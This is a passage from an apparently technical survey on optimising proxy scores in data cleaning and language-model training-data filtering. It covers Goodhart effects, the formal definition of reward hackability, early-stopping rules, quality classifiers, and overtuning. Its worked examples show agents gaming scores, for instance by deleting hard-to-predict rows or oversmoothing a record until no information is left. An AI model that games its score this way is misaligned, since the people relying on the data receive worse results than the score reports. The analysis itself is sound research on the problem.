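Such defects stay hidden in small tests. A search that draws ten candidates has about a one in ten chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of scores, while one that draws 112 has about a two in three chance. Gui and colleagues conclude that a test on a pool of candidates gives no guarantee about larger searches.

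They also looked for the problem in real data, testing 65 combinations of a task and a model that scores answers. In six of them, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. On this evidence, harmful selection is uncommon at modest search sizes (up to 32 answers per question) and concentrated in particular tasks. Nobody has run the same test on data-cleaning pipelines.

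### A decline without any luck

The score can also lead the agent too far even when the score itself is free of noise. Suppose the true values a sensor measures vary around zero with variance 1, and the sensor adds independent noise, also with variance 1. An agent cleans the data by multiplying each reading by a number w between 0 and 1, which pulls it towards the average. The agent's task is to reduce roughness, measured here as the variance of the cleaned readings, which is 2w².

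Real data quality is measured differently, by the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between a cleaned reading and the true one. Cleaning removes a share 1 − w of the true value from each reading and leaves a share w of the noise, so the error is (1 − w)² + w².

| w | Roughness | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
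| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

As w falls from 1 to 0.5, the score and the data improve together. Below 0.5, roughness keeps improving while the error rises. At w = 0, the agent has replaced every reading with 0, which gives the smoothest possible record but leaves no information in it.

In this example the agent ends with the same error it started with, but with a better sensor it would make the data worse. If the noise variance is 0.25, the error is 0.25 with no smoothing, 0.20 at the best setting (w = 0.8) and 1 with full smoothing (w = 0), which is four times the error of the uncleaned data.

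Roughness alone can't be used to decide when to stop smoothing, because the best w depends on how much of the variation is noise, and roughness counts noise and real variation alike. This is an extremal effect, since a developer who tried only light smoothing would find that the score worked well. AlphaClean's air-quality function, which favoured smooth curves, carries the same risk, though it also penalised larger edits.

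### When can a proxy mislead at all?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask which proxies are safe however hard an agent optimises them. They call a proxy and a true goal *hackable* over a set of options if the two rank at least one pair of options in opposite orders. A pair tied in either ranking does not count.

In one example, a household robot's owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values the rooms equally. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth only one point to the owner, so neglecting it can never outweigh a gain in the proxy score. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

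The same arithmetic applies to a score that checks only some columns. If a table has 20 equally important columns, and the agent can repair any combination of them, the score can safely ignore only one. If it ignored two, the agent could gain a point by repairing one scored column while neglecting both ignored ones.

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem covers large sets of policies, such as the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. On such a set, an unhackable proxy is either constant, and so useless, or ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does. Restricting the set to policies with near-best proxy scores does not help.

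The condition is this strict because pipelines can be chosen at random. Suppose three pipelines have true qualities of 3, 2 and 0, and scores of 3, 1 and 0. Both measures put them in the same order. But a coin toss between the first and third pipelines has an expected value of 1.5 on both measures, which is higher than the second pipeline's score of 1 but lower than its true quality of 2.

This also shows that hackability may matter little in practice, because an agent that maximises the score here still picks the best pipeline. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

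Their second theorem, which is more encouraging, states that a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal always exists on a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and these points must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rise, fall or stay level along the line, so any proxy that is not constant ranks the policies either in the true order or in its exact reverse.

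### The geometry of a decline

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small artificial decision problems, such as grids and branching trees, and optimised a proxy under increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as the pressure rose.

Their explanation is geometric. The points that represent policies fill a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward are each a direction in that space. If the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees, the true reward also rises as the agent moves through the interior along the proxy's direction. When the agent hits a face, it has to slide along it, which may lower the true reward.

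An invented example shows how a useful score can become harmful. An agent has ten hours to divide between filling gaps and checking values. The score counts only the hours spent filling gaps, although an hour of checking is worth three times as much. At first, the agent spends five hours checking and leaves five idle.

| Filling | Checking | Idle | Score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
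| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first the agent raises the score by using idle hours, and the data improve. Once the idle hours run out, it can raise the score only by taking hours away from checking. The score was incomplete from the start, but it did no harm while there were still idle hours to use.

Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for early stopping. The developer supplies an angle θ at least as large as the true angle between proxy and goal. The agent stops when the score's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. In the example, the true angle is about 72 degrees, whose sine is 0.95. The score gains 1 per unit of distance while the agent uses idle hours, but only 0.71 once it has to give up checking time for filling. The rule therefore stops the agent at five hours of checking and five of filling, where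 quality peaks.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against every goal within the angle θ. If an hour of checking were worth only half an hour of filling, the same rule would stop the agent at a quality of 7.5, when it could have reached 10 by continuing. The rule gives no protection if the developer is too optimistic and sets θ too low. With θ at 40 degrees, the agent in the original example gives up all its checking hours.

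Marklund and colleagues reach a related conclusion, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Some proxy beats the best uninformed choice if it is optimised weakly enough, no matter how little information the designer can give about the true goal. But under certain conditions, in environments with an enormous number of possible outcomes, a sufficiently capable optimiser of such a proxy does worse than that uninformed choice. The result does not show how strongly to optimise.

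### What carries over to a finite set of pipelines

Skalse and colleagues' definition applies directly to a list of pipelines because it requires only two rankings. To be unhackable over L2C-TFM's 112 pipelines, a score must not reverse the true order of any of the 6,216 pairs. Merging two neighbouring places in the true ranking into a tie would produce such a score, but a developer would already have to know the true ranking to do this, so knowing that a safe proxy exists is of little practical help.

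Besides finiteness, the proofs assume that a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Mean squared error and model accuracy are properties of a finished table and may not be expressible as such a sum.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule also requires a continuous path and a meaningful distance between options. A list of pipelines has neither, but a developer can supply both by letting the agent choose among the pipelines at random and adjust the probabilities. The expected score and expected quality are then linear in those probabilities, and the cosine of the angle between them is the correlation between score and quality across the list. A correlation of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Someone has to measure the true quality of a sample of pipelines to estimate this correlation.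 The rule may also stop while the agent is still choosing at random among several pipelines, although the user needs one cleaned table.

When the list of pipelines is fixed, further search cannot change the winner once an agent has scored all 112, and a person can compare the few highest-scoring tables with trusted records. This protection weakens as the list grows, and a language model that writes its own cleaning code has no fixed list to exhaust.

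## Does stricter quality filtering of text give better training data?

Developers of language models clean web text mostly by deleting pages. A classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles a small trusted collection, and the developer discards pages that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold always raises the average score of the remaining pages, much as a longer search raises the score of a program that cleans data tables. Researchers can train a model at each threshold and compare the results, so text filtering offers some of the most direct evidence on whether optimising a quality score harder makes the data worse. Filtering usually helps up to a point, which varies with the classifier, the task and perhaps the amount of computing.

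### How a threshold selects pages

A high score does not mean that a page is typical of the trusted collection. As Nait Saada and colleagues explain, an ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + W(x))

T(x) is how common pages like x are in the trusted collection, and W(x) is how common they are on the web. Suppose biographies make up 10 per cent of the trusted collection and 5 per cent of the web, while worked chemistry problems make up 1 per cent of the collection and 0.1 per cent of the web. Biographies then score 0.67 and chemistry problems 0.91. A threshold of 0.8 removes every biography, although the trusted collection contains ten times as many biographies as chemistry problems.

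### Gao's experiment

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested whether stricter filtering keeps improving the data. The raw text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The trusted collection was OpenWebText2, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

Gao copied the filtering rule used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The rule keeps a page with quality score s if a random number from a Pareto distribution is greater than 1 − s, so some low-scoring pages get through. If the distribution starts at zero, the chance of keeping the page is (2 − s)^(−α), and a larger α makes the filter stricter.

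| α | Pages discarded | Chance of keeping a page that scores 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 25% | 44% | 83% |
| 3 | 76% | 13% | 30% | 75% |
| 4 | 83% | 6% | 20% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 3% | 13% | 62% |
| 8 | 93% | 0.4% | 4% | 47% |

Gao built a 40 GB training set at each of these six strengths and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on them. Filling 40 GB took roughly 580 GB of raw text with the strictest filter and about 70 GB with the lightest. Gao then tested the models on 13 tasks, including predicting the last word of a passage from a novel (LAMBADA) and answering questions about medical research (PubmedQA).

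Average accuracy rose as the filter tightened, then fell. On several tasks the models stayed near chance or the results varied too much to show a trend. Most of the other tasks followed the same rise and fall, and on almost every task the strictest filter did not produce the best model. The best setting differed from task to task. Gao's error bars account only for the limited number of test questions, not for variation between training runs of the same model, so the position of the peak is uncertain. GPT-3's developers had discarded about 98.7 per cent of their pages, more than Gao did at any setting.

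### Is the decline a regressional effect?

Strict filtering could make a training set worse in three ways. The score may be a poor proxy for quality and favour pages of little value. The remaining pages may be good individually but too alike. Or so few pages may remain that the model has to be trained on them many times. This last problem can't explain Gao's results, because all six training sets were the same size.

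To find out whether whole kinds of text were disappearing, Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from OpenWebText (an earlier collection of the same kind as OpenWebText2) and ran it on each filtered set. The share of book-like pages stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60 per cent of pages, then dropped sharply. Gao had reasoned that this share should rise as junk disappeared if the filter selected good writing in general. Pages resembling the abstracts of medical papers began to disappear earlier. In both cases, performance on the related task fell only after the text had begun to disappear. For LAMBADA, the share of pages discarded rose by about 20 percentage points in between.

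However, the design of this test makes such a drop likely whether or not quality falls. The filter selects pages that look like OpenWebText2, while the second classifier counts a page as book-like if it looks more like a book than like OpenWebText. Stricter filtering therefore tends to leave fewer pages that count as book-like.

Gao tentatively attributed the decline to the regressional Goodhart effect, in which selection favours pages whose scores are too high by chance. But as with the search through 112 pipelines, independent, normally distributed errors would slow the rise in quality, not reverse it.

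Gao also writes that the surviving pages share superficial features that satisfy the classifier. This systematic error does the most damage at strict thresholds, so it fits the extremal effect better than the regressional one. The pages may also have become too similar, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found a similar peak with another classifier. They filtered C4, a cleaned portion of Common Crawl, at four thresholds, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, and tested the models on question answering. The table gives the percentage change from a model trained on all of C4.

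| Share of C4 kept | Average of all questions | Books | Biomedical | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 |
| 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 |
| 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 |

The lightest filter gave the best average, though even the strictest did better than no filter. Answers to questions about books got worse at every threshold, even though the classifier's trusted collection included books. When Longpre and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 27 per cent of pages instead, the average fell by 3.1 per cent but book questions improved by 2.1 per cent. Biomedical questions benefited from filtering even though medical papers get low scores from this classifier. A developer therefore can't predict which tasks filtering will harm by checking which kinds of text score badly. Unlike Gao's, these training sets shrank as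 the filter tightened, so having less text may explain part of the decline under stricter filters.

### The case for filtering

Filtering often improves benchmark results. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model trained on text not filtered by a quality classifier averaged 63.3 per cent on ten standard benchmarks, while the one trained on the top 10 per cent of text according to an established classifier, DCLM-Baseline, averaged 64.8. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 54.6 to 63.1 per cent.

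Their own filter scores pages by how closely they resemble the benchmarks' training questions, and a model trained on the pages it selected averaged 66.5. They estimate that such a model needs about a fifth of the computing to match one trained on the unfiltered text.

Accuracy does not always decline at strict thresholds either. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-ranked fractions of a web crawl, always with enough text to avoid repetition. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the filter tightened. The exception was a filter based on mathematical web pages, where accuracy dipped at the strictest setting. The researchers suggest the selected pages had become too specialised.

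The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text. If it helped by making the training set resemble the trusted collection, a model trained on stricter selections should predict the trusted documents better. For most trusted collections, stricter filtering improved prediction at first but then made it worse, sometimes worse than with no filtering. Science accuracy usually kept improving over the same range.

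This happens because trusted collections contain some documents that resemble ordinary web text, and the classifier gives them low scores. When Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one trusted collection into ten groups by score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top group and sharply worsened prediction of the bottom one. The top group was also closer to the benchmark questions.

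In another test, they used a classifier to select the top 20 per cent of the crawl and treated this as a new, very large trusted collection. A model trained on that collection reached 50.1 per cent accuracy. They then trained a classifier on the collection, and a model trained on that classifier's top 1 per cent reached 53.8 per cent. Training on filtered text can therefore work better than training on the text used to define "good". But the second model's data had also passed a much stricter selection, which may account for part of the gain.

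### Length and style as cues for quality

A classifier can use any feature that separates trusted text from web text, even one unrelated to quality. The documents in OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and model-written answers, are shorter than typical web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca gave higher scores to shorter pages. The bias remained when they chose OpenOrca documents by length, and disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the web pages in the classifier's training data.

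In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how style affects quality scores. They asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10 per cent of the original length. Three classifiers then scored both versions of each page for educational value on a scale of 0 to 5.

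Rewriting raised the mean score from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu, the most resistant of the three, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 on the other two. One note about enjoying a cup of chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76. Of the pages that originally scored 2 or less, 5 to 7 per cent passed a threshold of 3 after rewriting. In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu, rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas.

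The fault lies partly with the language model whose grades the classifiers were trained to imitate. Human raters graded 100 of the documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

The experiment shows that style alone can change a filtering decision, but it does not measure the harm to training, because no language model was trained on the admitted pages. Rewriting may even make some pages more useful, and the Nemotron-CC developers rephrased web pages to produce more training text.

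A simplified model from Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, shows when a filter improves factual answers. They assume that a trained model gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training documents. Let p be the share of documents with the right answer, and let the filter keep a fraction r of those and a fraction w of the documents with wrong answers. After filtering, the probability of a right answer is

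pr / (pr + (1 − p)w)

If p is 0.9 and the filter keeps half of the right documents but only a tenth of the wrong ones, the probability that a kept document is right rises to 0.98. A filter that scores only style may keep both kinds at the same rate, leaving the probability at 0.9. If the wrong documents are better written, and the filter therefore keeps half of them but only 30 per cent of the right ones, the probability falls to 0.84.

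Choosing pages by their resemblance to benchmark questions has a similar weakness. Mizrahi and colleagues' filter gave the best results on the ten benchmarks it targeted, but the model trained on its selection averaged 44.2 per cent on 39 others, compared with 46.3 for the established classifier. They call this an example of Goodhart's law. When they targeted the 39 varied benchmarks instead, the average on the original ten was 65.0, still slightly above the established classifier's 64.8.

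### Lost diversity

Even a classifier that judged every page correctly could select a poor training set, because a page's value depends on what else is in the set. A set that already has a thousand clear explanations of photosynthesis gains little from another, but may gain a lot from its first page of computer code.

Code is a real example. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), a popular classifier probably gives too much weight to ordinary prose and too little to code, and models trained on its selection are weaker at predicting code. Adding code that the researchers had selected for variety closed part of the gap and gave the best overall results. Here a poor proxy reduced diversity, but the researchers could repair some of the damage by adding back the missing kind of text, without fixing the classifier.

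Nait Saada and colleagues found another sign that the highest-scoring pages may be too alike. They divided web pages into bands by score and trained a separate model on each band. Models trained on middle-scoring pages predicted the top 5 per cent of pages better than a model trained on those top pages. The researchers suggest this may be because the middle bands are more diverse.

### Repeating scarce text

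When a strict filter leaves less text than a training run needs, the run has to repeat the same text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the first repeat helps almost as much as new text and each later one helps less, until further repeats add almost nothing.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), models trained on the top 1 per cent of pages had a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, while those trained on the next 9 per cent had a loss of 2.33. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The paper attributes the gap to repetition, which can outweigh a better quality score, and recommends loosening the filter when good text is scarce.

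Other experiments favour strict filters, even though the filtered text has to be repeated in training. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered set could beat one pass over an unfiltered set ten times as large. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) reported a similar result for German. Its researchers selected 28 billion tokens of coherent, informative and educational text, about 5 per cent of the available documents, and trained a model for 100 billion tokens, or 3.6 passes over the selected text.

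That model averaged 39.2 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for a model that read 100 billion tokens of random web text once. The filtered set kept its lead after training doubled to 7.2 passes. The largest gain was on easy science questions, from 41.1 to 50.6 per cent, as one would expect from a filter that selects educational text.

In the same experiment, a model trained for 4.8 passes on 21 billion tokens from another group's filtered set averaged 33.1 per cent, worse than one trained on random text. Repetition alone probably does not explain this, because the first set held up under more of it. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the smaller, weaker models that graded the pages for that filter. If they are right, the filter's score was a poor proxy for quality. But the filtered documents were also much shorter, averaging about 300 tokens compared with 1,150, so the experiment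 does not isolate the cause.

### Does the best filter depend on compute?

Mizrahi and colleagues found that larger training runs do better with looser filters, even when no text is repeated. They measured the size of a run in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Keeping the top 3 per cent of text worked best at around 10²⁰ FLOPs, the top 10 per cent at around 10²², and the top 30 per cent beyond 10²³. They summarise the trend with a formula for the best percentage to keep, where C is the number of FLOPs:

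F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

A run with 10,000 times as much compute should therefore keep about ten times as large a share of the text. But the formula is based on only four filtering levels, and the result for 10²³ FLOPs is extrapolated from smaller runs.

Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same pattern with filters based on trusted collections. The best threshold varied between compute budgets, but they found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect that Mizrahi and colleagues' extrapolation explains the disagreement. The two groups also used different kinds of filter.

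Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough computing power, unfiltered text works best. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Approximate tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 340 million |
| Little repetition within a page | 45.3% | 300 million |
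| English only | 28.2% | 190 million |
| RefinedWeb (these rules and others) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then duplicate removal and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, often for many passes, and measured the average loss on three cleaner collections of text. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on it than on all five filtered versions. The largest model reached the lowest loss, 3.37, on the unfiltered sample. The smallest model never did better on unfiltered text than on text from the four looser filters.

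Scarcity explains part of this result, because the DCLM-Baseline version had only 14 million tokens to repeat. Mohri and colleagues therefore ran another test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. Training on the unfiltered sample still worked better, but that sample was nearly seven times as large. The experiment shows that a large model can gain more from extra text than it loses from the noise, but not that unfiltered text is better than an equal amount of filtered text.

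They also added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample. The first was random strings of letters, and a model with enough parameters did almost as well with them as without. The second was new web pages with their words in random order. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when the added text was eight times the size of the original sample. The shuffled pages may have helped because they still show which words occur together. The advantage disappeared on the first word of a document, where the model has no context for detecting whether the text is shuffled.

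To estimate what would happen at full scale, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They project that an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat its RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, which is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. That crawl is 24,000 times larger than any sample they tested. The projection also compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, so it can't be used to estimate when unfiltered text would beat text selected by a quality classifier.

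Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do more harm than junk, because a model can learn to recognise junk but may repeat a plausible error. They took web documents that matched exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and had a language model check whether they supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. But the crawl dates from before 2023, and the researchers say it's unclear whether a growing share of AI-written pages would change the result.

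## Is the accuracy of a model trained on the data a safe score?

The text-filtering experiments tested a filter by training a model on the pages it kept. Many agents that clean tables use the same test as their quality score, and keep the version of the table that trains the model with the best predictions.

Measuring a model's accuracy doesn't require a correct copy of the data, only rows with known outcomes, such as past loans that customers did or did not repay. Accuracy is also something the user wants. Invented values can make a completeness score perfect, but they will seldom help a model predict outcomes.

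There is good evidence that a model's accuracy follows the quality of its training data. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) trained four kinds of classifier to recognise which of three viruses a short DNA sequence came from. They changed a growing share of the letters in the training sequences, retrained the classifiers, and tested them on 6,000 unaltered sequences. Accuracy fell steadily, at about the same rate for all four, and collapsed when the chance of changing a letter reached about 75 per cent. If each changed letter is equally likely to become any of the other three, the training sequences are pure noise at that point, so a good score should collapse there.

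*CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) studied mostly real errors. For two of its datasets, people filled in missing values or corrected wrong labels by hand. Models trained on these corrected tables did better than models trained on the best automatic repair.

These experiments changed the data and then measured accuracy. A cleaning agent relies on the reverse inference, that a rise in accuracy means the data improved.

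### Deleting the rows that are hard to predict

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loans for training a model and another 1,000 for testing it. In each set, 800 rows are complete and 200 lack an income. A model trained on all 1,000 training rows correctly predicts 90 per cent of the complete test rows and 60 per cent of the incomplete ones, so its accuracy is (720 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.84.

An agent now deletes every incomplete row. The new model is still correct on 90 per cent of the complete test rows. But it was trained on no applicants with an unknown income, and it is correct on only 55 per cent of them.

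| | Tested on all rows | Tested on complete rows only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all rows | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Trained on complete rows only | 0.83 | 0.90 |

If the agent also cleans the test rows, its score rises from 0.84 to 0.90, but only because the test is easier. If it leaves the test rows unchanged, the same pipeline lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.83. The 0.83 is the better guide to how the model will perform, because people who leave out their income will keep applying for loans.

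Testing both models on the same rows is not enough if those rows are the easy ones. Both models score 0.90 on complete rows alone, which hides the loss. Li and colleagues usually compared models on a cleaned test set, but for missing values they filled the gaps in the test rows and kept them all, because a model in use has to make a prediction for every row.

The R2 reward in the L2C-TFM comparison has this weakness because the program cleans the table before splitting it into training and test parts. Berti-Equille warns that R2 can encourage an agent to remove too many outliers, and instead proposes R7, which squares the fraction of rows kept and gives the result a weight of 0.35. Deleting a fifth of the rows lowers R7 by 0.35 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.126, while a six-point rise in accuracy adds only 0.03.

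### What the search gained on held-out data

To measure what cleaning achieved, Berti-Equille set aside 20 per cent of each dataset's rows, chose pipelines using the rest, and tested each chosen pipeline once on the rows set aside. Berti-Equille ran the experiment on ten datasets with 15 per cent of their values removed at random, and repeated it with eight random seeds. Each search picked the best of 20 pipelines. The table gives the average results for TabPFN v2, the tabular foundation model. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

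| Treatment | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.841 | 0.756 | 0.046 |
| Mean imputation, rescaling from 0 to 1 | 0.842 | 0.758 | 0.047 |
| Search using a random forest's accuracy | 0.843 | 0.758 | 0.049 |
| Search using TabPFN v2's accuracy | 0.842 | 0.758 | 0.049 |
| Standard full clean | 0.807 | 0.685 | 0.059 |

The best search scored 0.002 higher than no cleaning, which is less than the usual variation between seeds. The pipelines had little to fix because the planted errors were all missing values, and TabPFN v2 flags missing values and rescales columns itself. Cleaning might help more with a model that cannot accept missing values, or with a table full of wrong values.

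The loss from the full clean is harder to interpret. About two-thirds of it comes from one dataset, ionosphere, where accuracy fell from 0.947 to 0.729. The paper describes the full clean as mean imputation followed by standardising each column. The treatment in the table's second row differs only in how it rescales the columns, and it left accuracy on ionosphere at 0.947. Something else, such as an outlier step missing from the description, probably caused the drop.

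The two searches used different models for the accuracy part of the reward. They also weighted the other parts differently, and only the TabPFN v2 reward squared the row retention. They chose the same pipeline in just 31 per cent of the 80 combinations of dataset and seed, but their average accuracy on the held-out rows differed by only 0.0006. Many different treatments of a table can therefore lead to equally good predictions, and an agent that picks between them by accuracy is choosing largely on noise. When Berti-Equille trained full reinforcement-learning policies with the two rewards, the policies agreed far more often, on 35 of 40 tests, again with no difference in accuracy.

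Berti-Equille also expanded the search from 112 pipelines to 834, mostly by adding finer settings, such as how many similar rows to average when filling a gap. The best reward rose by an average of 0.0007, with a p-value of 0.004. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. Accuracy on held-out rows showed no sign of benefit, changing by −0.0002 (p = 0.77).

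The significant result only confirms that a larger search finds a higher score. This was expected, because the longer list contains every pipeline on the shorter one, so its best reward can't be lower. The reward rose on nine datasets and tied on one, and the test gives a p-value of 0.004 whenever nine differences all have the same sign.

### Overfitting the validation score

An agent that compares many pipelines on the same test rows, called validation rows to distinguish them from held-out data, will favour pipelines that happen to suit those rows. The best evidence on how much harm this does comes from hyperparameter optimisation, the automated search for a model's best settings, such as the depth of a decision tree. Like a cleaning search, hyperparameter optimisation scores each candidate on the validation rows and keeps the best so far.

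Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed the records of seven large studies that had also measured each candidate's error on separate test rows. They looked for searches in which the validation score kept improving while the test error got worse, which they call overtuning. Their measure compares the candidates that led the search at some point:

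relative overtuning = (final test error − lowest test error of any leader) / (first test error − lowest test error of any leader)

Suppose the first candidate has a test error of 0.20, a later leader reaches 0.15, and the search ends with one at 0.17. The relative overtuning is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, so the search has lost 40 per cent of its earlier gain. If it ends at 0.22 instead, the relative overtuning is 1.4, and the first candidate would have been a better choice.

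About 60 per cent of the searches had no overtuning, and 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of their gain. But in about 10 per cent the final choice was worse than the starting point. These figures leave out the 38.5 per cent of searches that never improved the test result by more than 0.001, because the fraction of the gain lost is unstable when the gain is close to zero. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15 per cent ended below their starting point.

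These results are compatible with the earlier calculation, in which picking the luckiest of many pipelines still raised quality on average. A procedure can help on average and still leave one user in ten worse off, and a user who sees only the validation score can't tell whether they are among them.

Schneider and colleagues then examined 14,400 searches of up to 500 settings each. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, though the effect levelled off. By their estimates, using 5,000 rows instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by 47 per cent. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the rows, cut the odds by 38 per cent compared with a single split. Flexible models were much more prone to overtuning. The odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, were about five times those for a simple linear model. None of these searches cleaned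 data. A cleaning search has a further problem, because a pipeline may change the validation rows themselves.

CleanML provides more direct evidence, from 14 datasets and seven kinds of model. Li and colleagues repeated each comparison on 20 random splits and recorded whether cleaning made the model significantly better, significantly worse or neither. For missing values, they tested whether filling the gaps worked better than deleting the incomplete training rows. They then used the validation score to choose both the cleaning method and the model.

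| Type of error | Better | No clear change | Worse | Better when validation chose | Worse when validation chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% | 14 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Inconsistent spellings | 12% | 88% | 0% | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

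Li and colleagues recommend choosing a cleaning method by validation score, though they warn that this is not a "golden solution". They conclude that choosing this way makes a benefit more likely, but the table only partly supports this. For missing values and outliers, both harm and benefit became rarer. For duplicates, the chosen method still made the model worse in three of eight cases, because the detection programs had wrongly flagged distinct records as duplicates and deleting them removed useful information. With only six or eight cases for each of these three types of error, the differences could easily be due to chance.

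Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues found a bug in the CleanML software that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method (*Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, 2024). Li's team has since fixed the bug, but the published comparisons between methods may be unreliable.

### Rare classes

Accuracy gives every row equal weight, so a rare class hardly affects it. If 10 per cent of customers default, a model that predicts "will repay" for everyone has an accuracy of 0.90 and never identifies a defaulter. Its macro-F1, which gives the two classes equal weight, is only 0.47.

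The full clean in Berti-Equille's experiment lowered accuracy by 3.4 points but macro-F1 by 7.1 points. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On the bank-marketing data, where few customers accept the bank's offer, the full clean raised accuracy from 0.892 to 0.894 and lowered macro-F1 from 0.641 to 0.630. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but an agent that maximises accuracy would still choose the full clean.

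Berti-Equille tried using macro-F1 as the score on imbalanced datasets with wrong labels and a much larger list of 13,440 pipelines. Choosing by macro-F1 instead of accuracy raised macro-F1 on the test rows by 0.024, and the chosen pipelines beat no cleaning by 0.041. Computing the score with TabPFN v2 instead of a random forest raised the result by 0.029.

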